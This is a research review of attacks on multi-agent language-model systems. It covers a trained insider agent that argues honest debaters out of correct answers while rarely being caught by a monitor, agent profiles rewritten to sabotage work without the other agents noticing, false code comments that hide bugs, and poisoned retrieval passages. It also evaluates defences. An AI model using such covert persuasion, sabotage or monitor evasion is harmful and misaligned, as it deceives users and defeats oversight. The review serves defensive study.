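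The honest majority was right on 69.1% of the questions without an attack, 46.3% under the strongest earlier attack, and 25.6% with the insider present. The average accuracy of individual honest agents, the study's main measure, fell similarly, from 68.9% without an attack to 42.8% under that earlier attack and 25.4% with the insider. A version of the method that Amayuelas and colleagues used to select more convincing arguments lowered this average only to 57.8%.

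A comparison with an untrained insider is the best evidence that the arguments themselves lowered the honest agents' accuracy. The untrained insider ran on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with the same hostile instructions, and repeated the same wrong answer in every round. It lowered the honest agents' accuracy to 61.0%. The two insiders differed only in what they argued, so the difference of about 36 points between their results must come from their arguments.

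In the tally model from the previous section, if the honest agents started with five points in their tallies and only counted answers, an agent that kept repeating the same wrong answer would lower their accuracy from 69% to about 53% over three exchanges. The tally size is invented, so the exact figure means little. Still, a fall to 25% is hard to explain by counting alone, while the untrained insider did less harm than counting would predict.

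Some of the honest agents' errors were elementary. When asked for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in Python, one honest agent correctly answered 10, then changed its answer to 12 after the insider presented a false calculation.

Two features of the experiment probably made the agents easier to mislead. One of the three honest agents was told to be extremely suggestible and to prefer other agents' answers to its own. The agents also had to keep each argument to one to three sentences, which left little room to work through a problem again. But the two neutral agents must often have given in too, because average accuracy would still have been about 46% if the suggestible agent had lost every correct answer and they had lost none. This assumes that all three were equally accurate without an attack.

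The insider was also difficult to detect. Ju and colleagues gave the transcript of each debate to a monitor, another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, and asked it which agent, if any, was the adversary. It identified the insider in 13.0% of the debates, compared with 58.7% for the strongest earlier attack and 27.1% for the earlier attack that was hardest to detect. The monitor also named an agent as the adversary in 20.5% of the debates without an attack, so removing the agents it named would have excluded many honest ones. In 68.5% of the debates with an insider, the honest majority chose the insider's answer and the monitor failed to identify the insider.

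These results carried over to four sets of questions that the insider had not seen in training. The honest agents' accuracy fell by 38 to 53 percentage points, including from 84.0% to 33.7% on medical licensing questions. Rewording the honest agents' instructions reduced the effect only slightly. But all the debates used Qwen3.5-9B for the honest agents. Ju and colleagues varied the target model and the insider's position only in a separate game about agreeing on a number.

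### Defences against the insider

The study tested three defences derived from research on the Byzantine generals problem, all of which filter what an honest agent reads. With W-MSR, an agent ignores the dissenting reply that has the least support. With SAC, a separate model scores the replies, and the agent can discard one that scores lower than its own. With CP-WBFT, an agent sees only replies from agents at least as confident as itself. Confidence is measured from the model's probabilities, not from the confidence it states. The last defence, adversarial training, changes the honest agents. The figures are the honest agents' average accuracy, in per cent.

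| Defence | Without an attack | With the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| SAC | 68.3 | 36.8 |
| W-MSR | 68.4 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial training | 71.3 | 68.8 |

W-MSR recovered just under half of the loss, SAC about a quarter and CP-WBFT about a sixth. W-MSR has a weakness in debate, because once the insider has convinced one honest agent, the insider's answer has two supporters and may no longer be the least popular.

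For adversarial training, Ju and colleagues collected the honest agents' replies to the insider. They trained the model to prefer replies in which an agent kept its answer from the attack-free debate over replies in which it gave in. The agents never received the correct answers. Their accuracy under attack rose to 68.8%, almost the original level, and reached 68.1% against the strongest earlier attack, which the training had not included.

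This is by far the best result, but the researchers did not retrain the insider against any of the defences, which a determined adversary could do. Teaching an agent to hold on to its earlier answer is also risky, because debate is useful only if agents change their minds when corrected. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) argues for training models to do both. The trained debaters stayed as accurate when there was no attack, which is reassuring, but the experiment did not test whether they would still listen to one correct agent arguing against several wrong ones.

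### Failing to agree

A group can also fail by never settling on an answer. This is often less dangerous than agreeing on a falsehood, because a system that reaches no decision can refer the question to a human or try again.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a game in which no answer is better than another. Each honest agent starts with a number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a reason and reads the others' proposals. The game stops when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

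Even without an adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for groups based on Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for those based on the smaller Qwen3-8B. It also fell with group size, from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen. These rates are surprisingly low, because every agent sees the same list of proposals. If they all followed a fixed rule, such as taking the lowest number, they would agree after one exchange.

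The researchers then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent greatly reduced the success rate. Most failures were games that ran out of time, and the groups almost never agreed on an invalid number. The study tried only one hostile strategy, with 25 runs per setting, so a better adversary might still be able to steer a group to a number of its choice.

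Instructions that mentioned that hostile agents might exist lowered the success rate of adversary-free Qwen3-14B groups from 75.4% to 59.1%. Agents that distrust the others are harder to mislead, but they also take longer to agree with them.

Ju and colleagues used a similar game, with three honest agents, one insider and positions from 0 to 20. The honest agents reached agreement within ten rounds in 45.8% of games without an attack and in 14.0% with an insider trained for this game. An agent that just named random positions also lowered the rate, to 30.4%, and one that always chose the end of the range farthest from the others lowered it to 24.4%. A group that already has trouble agreeing is easy to disrupt, so this result is weaker evidence of persuasion than the debate result.

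More rounds helped only partly. With four to eight honest agents and 50 rounds, 34–38% of attacked groups agreed, compared with 52–64% of groups that were not attacked. The filters also worked differently than in debate. Without an attack, CP-WBFT raised agreement from 45.8% to 71.5%, while SAC lowered it to 25.1%. CP-WBFT did nothing against the insider, with agreement at 13.8%. A defence that works well against one kind of failure may therefore be useless or harmful against the other.

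The insider's effect depended heavily on its position. In groups with five honest agents, the insider reduced agreement from 38.4% to 17.7% when every agent could hear all the others. At the centre of a star, where all messages passed through it, the insider reduced agreement from 24.1% to 1.8%. When it was at the edge of a star with a stubborn honest agent in the centre, agreement rose from 80.4% to 88.1%. The insider was also ineffective at the end of a chain, but the honest agents in a chain almost never agreed even without it. The insider apparently needs direct contact with agents to influence them, which it always had in the debates.

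Ju and colleagues also put the insider, without retraining, into groups running on six other models. It did more harm than any other attack on four of them. With Qwen2.5-32B, agreement fell from 95.5% to 20.7%. On Qwen2.5-14B, an attacker with only written instructions did slightly more damage. Gemma-3-12B was the exception in that every attack on it was fairly weak, and the trained insider lowered agreement only from 94.1% to 75.3%. The study doesn't establish why. Gemma's high agreement without an attack doesn't explain it, because other models that agreed just as often did much worse under attack.

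### An adviser who misleads a leader

In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which a leader discusses an engineering calculation with one or more advisers and then decides alone, without a vote. This design is closer to the vertical form of AgentVerse than to a debate among equals, so the percentages are not comparable with those above. However, the results show some of the conditions under which an agent accepts a false claim.

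In the basic test, the leader had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe while an adviser insisted on a wrong formula for friction. A leader running on GPT-4o mini accepted the wrong answer in every run without a warning that the adviser was misleading, and in 43% of runs with one. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini never accepted it, although with about 30 runs per setting, the true rate could be as high as 12%. Even so, GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 62% of its runs.

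Small errors misled the leader more often than large ones. In a problem about a bending beam, the leader usually caught the error when the adviser used the formula for the wrong shape of beam, but it was misled much more often when the adviser used the formula for the right shape turned on its side. In a division problem, it accepted a wrong value half the time, apparently treating the error as rounding.

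The order of speaking also mattered. When a helpful adviser spoke before a misleading one, the leader was never misled. When the misleading adviser spoke first, the leader was misled 30% of the time, although the paper gives 46.7% for the same arrangement elsewhere. In a debate where all agents answer at the same time, no agent has the advantage of speaking first in the first round. A system in which agents take turns, such as an AutoGen group chat, may be more vulnerable to a misleading agent that speaks first.

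### Model sizes and missing comparisons

The experiments show that one agent can talk others out of correct answers, and that the quality of its arguments can matter more than how often it repeats them. The evidence is mainly from small models. The open models that had to resist a false answer in a debate had 8 to 14 billion parameters. Models of up to 32 billion appeared only in the number game, which had no factually correct answer. The GPT models may be much larger, but OpenAI has not published their sizes.

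Larger models may well be harder to mislead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found larger models and reasoning models less easily persuaded, and the engineering results with GPT-4o and o3-mini are consistent with this. But size alone is a poor predictor. The insider did far more damage to Qwen2.5-32B than to Qwen2.5-14B in the number game, and GPT-4o lost half its accuracy as a single listener in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. None of the debates tested a trained persuader against large reasoning models, which can check a calculation at length before they reply. Nor did anyone train a large model as the insider; the one that defeated the nine-billion-parameter agents had only four billion parameters.

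The persuasion experiments also do not compare an attacked debate with a self-consistency vote whose samples received the same false arguments, the comparison that would matter most to someone choosing between the two methods. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does vary a debate's exposure, by giving a false fact to one or all of three agents.

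## Self-consistency and debate compared at equal exposure

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* also compares debate with self-consistency at equal exposure, which the persuasion experiments do not. Becker, Wahle and colleagues gave a false passage to k of three debaters, with k from zero to three. They also gave it to k of three independent samples of the same model and took a majority vote. For example, with k = 1 and a question about leap years, one debater would read a page that lists 1900 as a leap year, then discuss the question with two agents that had not read it. In the matching vote, one of the three samples would read the page, and none would see another's answer. Because exposure is equal, a difference between the two results mostly reflects the discussion.

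Each group ran on a single model, either Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. The groups answered 183 questions from WinoGrande (which of two words fits a sentence), 114 from ETHICS (whether most people would find an action ethical) and 98 from Complex Web Questions (facts that take several steps to find). Llama wrote the false passages. The other two models checked whether each one supported a wrong answer, and only those that passed went into the debates. On the two multiple-choice tasks, the passages that passed lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the others did, so the results apply to unusually effective misinformation.

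The debaters spoke in a fixed order and read each other's recent messages. After three turns they stated their final answers and voted anonymously, with up to two more turns to break a tie. The researchers chose at random which speaking positions received the passage.

### One misinformed participant, or two

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ethics task, where the pattern is clearest.

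| Misinformed, out of three | Llama: vote | Llama: debate | GLM: vote | GLM: debate | GPT-OSS: vote | GPT-OSS: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| One | 87.7 | 80.7 | 85.1 | 77.8 | 84.8 | 73.1 |
| Two | 35.1 | 56.1 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 38.6 | 52.6 |
| Three | 32.2 | 43.3 | 20.2 | 44.2 | 30.1 | 43.0 |

Without misinformation, debate and voting did about equally well. With one misinformed agent, debate scored 7 to 12 percentage points lower than voting on the ethics questions, 2 to 8 points lower on WinoGrande, and within 4 points of voting on the factual questions. It was never significantly better on any task. After correction for the study's 72 comparisons, debates that had one misinformed agent and ended in a vote were significantly worse only for GPT-OSS on ethics and Llama on WinoGrande. Debate also did worse in the other ethics comparisons,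 but those results are less certain.

With two or three misinformed participants, debate does better than the vote, recovering up to 24 points. The vote's accuracy drops sharply between one and two because the misinformed samples become the majority, while the debate's accuracy falls more gradually. Debate is therefore generally a little less accurate than the vote when few agents are misinformed and much more accurate when most are. The exception is Llama on WinoGrande, where debate was about 7 points worse than the vote at every level of exposure above zero. The recovery is also only partial, since a debate among three misinformed agents still scored 16 to 45 points below a single sample that had not read the passage.

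Some of that recovery may come from reconsidering rather than from discussion. Each debater had at least three turns to reconsider, but each sample answered only once. And when all three debaters have read the same false passage, none has better information to share. A control group of agents that revise without reading each other, like the one in *The Cost of Consensus*, would separate the two explanations, but this study had none.

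### Why one misinformed debater does damage

The study found no sign that the misinformed debater was especially persuasive, even though its passage gave it something to cite. After disagreeing in the first turn, an uninformed agent switched to the other agent's answer in the second turn in 10–32% of cases if the other agent was misinformed, and in 26–71% of cases if it was also uninformed. Part of the difference arises because the other agent is usually right when it is uninformed.

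The misinformed agent does damage because it disagrees often. It gave a different answer from a given peer in 50–93% of cases, while two uninformed agents differed in 7–39%. Each disagreement gives an honest agent an opportunity to switch answers. The average debate had 0.17 to 0.53 switches towards the misinformed agent's answer and 0.03 to 0.15 towards an uninformed peer's.

Speaking order also mattered. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer 24–62% of the time when it spoke last, and at most 17% of the time when it spoke first. Wiesmeier and colleagues found the opposite in their engineering study, where a misleading adviser did more harm when it spoke before a helpful one. The two studies differ too much in design to say which order is safer in general.

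On the ethics task, debate spread errors among the agents more than it added to them. The misinformed agent answered wrongly in 53–64% of first turns and 31–47% of third turns, while the uninformed agents' error rate rose from 16% to 26–31%. The average error rate across the three agents started at about 30% and changed little. But when one agent makes most of the errors, the other two can outvote it, so spreading the errors makes the vote less reliable. The tally model of Choi and colleagues predicts both the steady average accuracy and the less reliable vote.

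Honest majorities also did not usually win by changing the misinformed agents' answers. In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer finished with the right one.

For a reader interested in attacks, the study's biggest limit is that its agents are misinformed rather than hostile. They follow the normal debate instructions and can give up the false answer, and the passage does not change in response to objections. A trained persuader keeps its answer and chooses its arguments. A hostile sample would also damage a vote more than a misinformed one, since samples that had read the passage still got 23–33% of the ethics questions right, but it would affect only its own answer. The gap between debate and voting would therefore probably widen with one hostile participant, though Becker and colleagues did not test this.

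### The last speaker, a warning and a verifier

The study's second way to end the debates, misleadingly called consensus, takes the last speaker's answer in the final turn. With one misinformed agent on the ethics task, this rule scored 15 to 20 points below the matched vote of independent samples, and all three differences were significant after correction. Most of the extra loss came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last. With three misinformed agents, the last speaker's answer ranged from about as accurate as the debaters' vote to 9 points more accurate.

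The researchers advise developers to choose between the two rules based on the share of agents they expect to be misinformed, but few developers will know that share. The advice may also depend on group size, because in the five-agent debates the last speaker's answer was at least as accurate as a vote in nearly every configuration, including most of those with a misinformed minority. For GLM, though, much of this advantage arose because the scoring program could not read some of the votes.

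The researchers added one sentence to every debater's instructions, warning that extra information might be wrong and asking the agents to check it against their own knowledge. This worked fairly well. When all three agents had read the false passage, accuracy rose by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under the last-speaker rule, and the gain was clear in eight of nine combinations of model and task. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning raised accuracy under voting by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande and, for GPT-OSS only, on ethics. When the passage was true or absent, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting, but under the last-speaker rule GLM lost 7 points on WinoGrande when there was no passage.

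These gains are more consistent than those from the warnings about hostile agents in the persuasion experiments, probably because a document, unlike a hostile agent, cannot argue back when doubted. The study did not give the same warning to independent samples, so it does not show whether debate would beat voting if both had the warning. With one misinformed agent on the ethics task, the warning raised the GPT-OSS debate from 71.1% to 79.8%, still below the vote's 84.8% without a warning.

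A more elaborate precaution did not improve accuracy. Before the final vote, a verifier agent read the debate and listed every claim that the question itself did not support. Its report changed 2% to 25% of the final answers, but accuracy was never higher than when the vote was rerun on the same debates without the report. On ethics, the report lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points for Llama and GLM. The researchers attribute the failure to timing, because the report arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. The verifier's instructions may also have contributed, since they covered correct background knowledge from honest agents as well as false claims.

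Debate also used far more tokens (word fragments), about 10,000 to 50,000 per question compared with 900 to 4,800 for three samples. For Llama, one debate used as many tokens as more than 60 samples. If a third of those samples were given the false passage, the voting arithmetic suggests that a vote among all of them would be more accurate than a vote among three on questions that the model usually answers correctly.

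### When every voter reads the same passage

Taking more samples does not help if the model is given the false passage for every one. On the ethics task, Becker and colleagues found that a vote of 15 such samples was right 15–33% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 20–32% for a vote of three.

Using different models doesn't solve the problem either. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system in which Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama model read the same five retrieved passages and voted. They chose models from three companies to make the models' errors as independent as possible. They then tested the system on 100 questions from the Natural Questions collection, replacing some of the passages with false ones that all supported the same wrong answer. They counted an attack as successful if the system returned that answer.

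| False passages out of five | Attack success | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when they were almost always wrong. Mohanty and colleagues describe agreement as anti-correlated with correctness, but this overstates the result, because agreement was nearly as high when all five passages were genuine and lowest when the passages were mixed. Agreement therefore measures how consistent the passages are with each other, and five false passages can be perfectly consistent. Each setting was run only once, but a difference between 2% and 99% attack success at almost the same level of agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

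In some mixed cases Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the passages contradicted each other, but the two smaller models outvoted it. The system was designed to respond to disagreement by dropping the passage it trusted least and searching again. It often dropped the true passage, because several false passages repeating one claim supported each other and the system trusted them more. When an adversary formatted the false documents to get past an initial filter, 62% of attacks on the complete system succeeded, compared with 56% on a single undefended model. On a second set of questions, HotpotQA, the rates were 85% and 86%, so the vote and the other remaining checks gave no useful protection on either set.

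The researchers conclude that isolating the passages makes the votes independent. They point to an earlier system, RobustRAG, which produces a separate answer from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. One false passage in five then misleads one voter in five, which restores the condition under which voting did well against debate. Isolation does not help if most of the passages are false, and it is awkward for questions that require combining several documents.

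### When the model's commonest answer is wrong

Voting can also lower accuracy, even without any false information, if the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote of 64 samples will then be right only about one time in six.

This happens often when small models answer hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two models for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. In the example above, the vote loses about 13 points, but it would gain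 about 43 if the percentages were reversed.

In Bahuguna's tests, agreement among the first few samples was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. One rule stopped after eight samples if at least six of them agreed and otherwise used all 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always using 64, so it saved samples but did not avoid the bad votes. Even on the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. A rule based on the model's average uncertainty over each word did no better. Stronger models should have fewer questions where the most common answer is wrong, but the study did not test any.

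The number of samples an adversary must change depends on the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. In the earlier example of 40 samples, where 25 leap years beat 26 by 31 votes to 7, the adversary would have to switch thirteen votes from 25 to 26. If the count were 15 to 13, with the other votes scattered, switching two would be enough. The same exposure can therefore change the result on a hard question while having no effect on an easy one.

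### When honest replies are worded differently

A vote on free-form answers also depends on how a program decides which answers match. On the factual questions that Becker and colleagues used, no two of the three samples had identical text in 23–58% of the votes, and the researchers then used the first sample. For Llama with no misinformation, debate scored 2 points below the vote under that rule, but it would have scored 11 points above the vote if the researchers had counted every question without a majority as wrong.

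An adversary can benefit from the same problem. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested an assistant that answered questions about company policy from a store of ten genuine entries and one false one. The assistant ran five times for each question, each time with five entries drawn at random. Runs that included the false entry repeated its claim in much the same words. The other runs worded their replies differently from one another, often to say that they did not know. A vote that counts identical text counts each of these honest replies separately, so two matching false replies can beat three honest ones. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect.

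When Sharma counted replies with identical text as votes for the same answer, the false answer won in 14 of 15 scenarios (93.3%). Sharma then had a judge model label the same replies as correct, malicious or neither, and counted the labels instead. The false answer won in only 2 of the 15 (13.3%). Only the counting method changed, but 15 scenarios is a small sample. Across 450 trials, the false answer won 37.8% of the time when labels were counted, and Sharma did not repeat the text count at that size. Counting labels therefore probably helps much less than the first comparison suggests.

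The larger figure is close to what exposure alone would predict. Each run reads the false entry with probability 5/11, so at least three of the five runs read it in 41.5% of cases. When the runs drew from a pool of twenty entries, the predicted rate fell to 10.4% and the measured rate to 8.0%. With the smaller pool, at least two runs read the false entry in 75% of cases, so if two matching replies are enough to win, even the 93.3% for identical text may be somewhat high. Fifteen scenarios are too few to tell, and the way the program broke ties could also have raised that figure.

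The labels would be hard to use in a working system, which does not know in advance which answer is correct and which is malicious. It could instead group replies that mean the same thing and count the replies in each group. The model that does the grouping would then have some of the power of a judge, since it could merge two different answers or split the honest majority again.

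## Fault injection in six systems doing ordinary tasks

We can learn little about pipelines from the experiments on voting and debate, because agents in a pipeline do different jobs and don't vote. Huang and colleagues tested whether a system's structure determines how much a faulty agent harms it. They put one faulty agent at a time into six systems, which wrote code, did arithmetic, translated sentences and judged pieces of text.

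The six systems fall into three classes borrowed from management science. In a linear system, messages travel one way, from each agent to the next. In a flat system, messages only travel back and forth between agents. A hierarchical system has both kinds of connection. Two of the six systems are new to this report, and both only write code. Self-collaboration passes work from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In Solo Performance Prompting (SPP), a single model plays several characters who discuss the problem.

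| System | Class | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final output | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Engineer | Test engineer | All four |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester | Code |
| CAMEL | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User agent | All four |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | Programmer | AI assistant | Code |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | One debater | Judge | All four |
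| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic | All four |

The entry for CAMEL is a little misleading because the assistant, which is the faulty agent, also writes the final program on coding tasks. It has instructions to copy out its latest code once the user agent declares the task done. In all six systems, the honest agents did not know that one of the others was faulty.

### Two ways of making a fault

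The first method, AutoTransform, rewrites an agent's profile, as described earlier. A language model identifies the agent's task, lists ways to get it wrong without the other agents noticing, and adds them to the profile.

The second method, AutoInject, intercepts an honest agent's messages. The researchers choose what share of the messages to alter, what share of the lines to replace in each one, and what type of error to add. By default, AutoInject replaces a fifth of the lines in every message. Of 80 errors it put into code, 23 were index or range errors, 20 were calculation errors and 12 were logic errors. In the leap-year function, a range error might leave out the last year.

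GPT-3.5 wrote all the new profiles and altered lines, while the agents ran on GPT-3.5 in one set of experiments and GPT-4o in another. In the GPT-4o systems, the altered lines therefore came from a weaker model than the agents that had to spot them, but an agent with a rewritten profile had GPT-4o's full ability to carry out the sabotage.

### Losses by structure

The three classes ranked in the same order for both models and both methods. The table shows how many points each class lost, averaged over tasks scored from 0 to 100.

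| Model and fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rewritten profile | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten profile | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues give the averages in the last row in their abstract, but write them as percentages rather than percentage points. Their conclusion gives the losses of the hierarchical systems as 12.1% and 9.2%, which are proportions of the clean score for GPT-3.5 alone (6.43 and 4.88 points out of 53.00). An earlier version of the study gave 22.6% and 23.6%, calculated in the same way but from the code task only. All of these figures describe the same two systems, so a quoted figure is unclear unless the writer says which one it is.

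A better backbone model did not protect the linear systems. With a rewritten profile, they scored 30.1 on GPT-4o and 38.2 on GPT-3.5, although the clean systems scored almost 12 points higher on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-4o follows the faulty profile more reliably, while GPT-3.5 tends to revert to honest work.

### The six systems on code

Coding is the only task with results from all six systems, two in each class. On the other three tasks, MetaGPT is the only linear system and CAMEL is the only flat one. The coding task uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and the score is the percentage solved. These results are for GPT-3.5 with every message from the faulty agent altered.

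| System | Clean | Semantic errors, a fifth of lines | Syntactic errors, a fifth of lines | Semantic errors, three-fifths of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-collaboration | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 | 18.3 |
| CAMEL | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 | 10.4 |
| SPP | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 15.9 |
| MAD | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 | 47.4 |
| AgentVerse | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 | 37.8 |

Code with a semantic error runs but does the wrong thing, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0. A syntactic error, such as a missing colon, breaks the rules of the programming language.

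With the default semantic errors, most of the hierarchical systems' advantage comes from MAD. MAD lost 8.5 points, while AgentVerse lost 23.2, the same as MetaGPT. The two hierarchical systems differ by 14.7 points, more than the 13.4 points between the hierarchical and linear averages. The flat systems also lost slightly more than the linear ones, which reverses part of the overall ranking. AgentVerse did keep more of its clean score than MetaGPT (68% compared with 54%), so its design may have some benefit, but a much smaller one than the class averages suggest.

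Syntactic errors change the ranking of the classes again. Self-collaboration lost less than a point because its external compiler catches such errors. This brought the average loss for linear systems down to 10.7 points, compared with 12.2 for hierarchical ones. For syntactic errors, a tool that checks the code mattered more than a system's class. Semantic errors did more harm on average, but AgentVerse and SPP did worse with syntactic ones.

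### How often the errors appear

Huang and colleagues conclude that altering more messages does more damage than altering more lines in each message. Comparing settings that alter the same total amount of text tests this conclusion. If messages are similar in length, altering 20% of the lines in 60% of messages changes about 12% of all lines, as does altering 60% of the lines in 20% of messages. The six systems averaged 47.5 in the first case and 53.8 in the second, so spreading the errors across more messages did more harm. When the total was 8% of lines, however, the two averages were almost equal, at 52.9 and 53.1.

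Self-collaboration caused the tie. The other five systems did worse when the errors were spread over more messages, at both error totals. Self-collaboration did much worse when the errors were concentrated in fewer messages, scoring 39.0 with 40% of the lines altered in 20% of messages and 65.9 with 20% of the lines altered in 40% of messages. The study does not explain why.

The general pattern arises because a message full of errors is conspicuous, so other agents ask for a correction. Asking helps only if the faulty agent's next message is likely to be correct. When AutoInject altered every message, raising the share of altered lines from a fifth to three-fifths lowered the average from 39.2 to 22.8. At least in these systems, an adversary who controls only occasional messages therefore has reason to put few errors in each, while one who controls every message can do more damage by adding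 more.

Longer conversations didn't repair the injected errors either. In CAMEL, conversations that ended in correct code averaged 9.3 rounds without injected errors and 8.9 with them. Those that ended in incorrect code averaged 9.8 and 11.6 rounds, respectively. The agents apparently detected that something was wrong with the harder problems and kept working without success.

A false comment in the code could also keep honest agents from objecting to an error. In one example, a function had to report whether a bank balance ever fell below zero, but it returned the wrong answer when that happened. Another agent found the mistake when the code had no comment, but approved the same faulty line when a false comment said that the bug had been fixed. Huang and colleagues say that comments of this kind could mislead all six systems. A tester could have checked the function by running it on a simple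 example instead of relying on the comment.

### Differences between tasks

Each arithmetic question has an intuitive answer that is wrong. For example, someone who walks up a hill at one metre per second and down the same path at three has an average speed of 1.5 metres per second, not 2. In the translation task, the system translates Chinese sentences with ambiguous words or phrases, and a program scores how close each translation is to a reference. In the text evaluation task, the system decides whether ChatGPT or another model, Vicuna-13B, gave the better reply to a prompt, or if they tied.

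Another version of the study, *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), gives averages for each task.

| Task | GPT-3.5: clean | Rewritten profile | Altered messages | GPT-4o: clean | Rewritten profile | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 64.7 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 81.9 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Arithmetic | 30.0 | 22.7 | 25.0 | 60.0 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| Translation | 69.1 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 71.4 |
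| Text evaluation | 45.5 | 43.7 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 52.9 | 54.3 |

Faulty agents clearly did more harm on code and arithmetic than on translation and text evaluation. The researchers attribute this to the fact that one wrong line can break a program, while translation and evaluation tolerate small variations. That is plausible, but the performance measures probably contributed too. Random guessing among three options would score about 33 on text evaluation, so a system that starts at 45.5 can drop only about 12 points before it does no better than chance. A translation can also get the one ambiguous phrase that matters wrong and still resemble the reference.

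The arithmetic results are also too imprecise to rank against the code results. Each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so the largest average loss, 9.3 points, amounts to fewer than five questions per system.

The GPT-4o figures in this table can't include all the linear results. With rewritten profiles, the linear systems lost an average of 37 points across the tasks, which is incompatible with average losses of 1 to 9 points per task across all the systems. The earlier version, with the 22.6% and 23.6% figures, adapted only CAMEL, MAD and AgentVerse to all four tasks. It gave the same task averages, so the averages in this table may date from that version. Losses probably do differ between tasks, but the table isn't a reliable estimate of how much a pipeline would lose.

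This also affects the structural ranking, because each class's score is an average over tasks. Two tasks on which faults have little effect can make a system look more resilient than it is at writing code.

### When errors improved the results

Huang and colleagues list ten combinations of system, task and model in which altering a message raised the final score, all involving MAD, CAMEL or AgentVerse. Rewriting a profile raised it only once, for MAD on text evaluation with GPT-4o.

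They give two explanations. The first is that an obvious error can prompt a review that the code would not have received if it had looked correct. In a CAMEL conversation about a function for Fibonacci numbers, the assistant's code already contained a mistake, and AutoInject added a second one just below it. The user agent noticed only the new mistake and asked for a correction, but the assistant corrected both when it revised the code.

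The second explanation is that identical models may get stuck repeating the same arguments in a debate, and a strange message can break the pattern. This would fit MAD, whose designers wanted agents to disagree. But eight of the ten improvements were on translation or text evaluation, where scores barely changed, so some may be due to chance. The largest improvement, 12.1% for MAD on text evaluation, amounts to at most ten of the 80 comparisons. For GPT-4o, the largest was 4.2% for MAD on code, or at most seven of 164 problems. These results aren't a good reason to add errors deliberately, since a second review could have the same benefit without the risk.

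### Faulty instructors and faulty workers

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues put the fault in an agent that does the work. In a separate test on code, they compared this with a fault in an agent that tells others what to do. CAMEL scored 25.3 with a faulty user agent and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

An honest assistant's job is to follow instructions, so it has little reason to question a bad one. A faulty product manager can also mislead every agent after it, as in the earlier example of requirements that wrongly list 1900 as a leap year. The direction of the result makes sense, but the evidence is weak because differences of four and five points are only six to eight HumanEval problems.

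The comparison is also inconsistent. Huang and colleagues say they rewrote the profiles of all four agents for this test, but the two worker scores are the same as those for altered messages in the main experiment. In *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration*, CAMEL scores 32.5 when the assistant has a rewritten profile. Using that score would make the gap between a faulty user agent and a faulty assistant seven points instead of four. The MetaGPT comparison may also mix rewritten profiles with altered messages.

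### Why the ranking doesn't isolate structure

Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same job. This explanation supports redundancy as much as hierarchy. It fits MAD well, since the honest debater writes a complete answer and an honest judge can choose it. If the honest debater were right 80% of the time and the judge recognised a right answer 90% of the time, the system would be right 72% of the time even if the other debater were always wrong.

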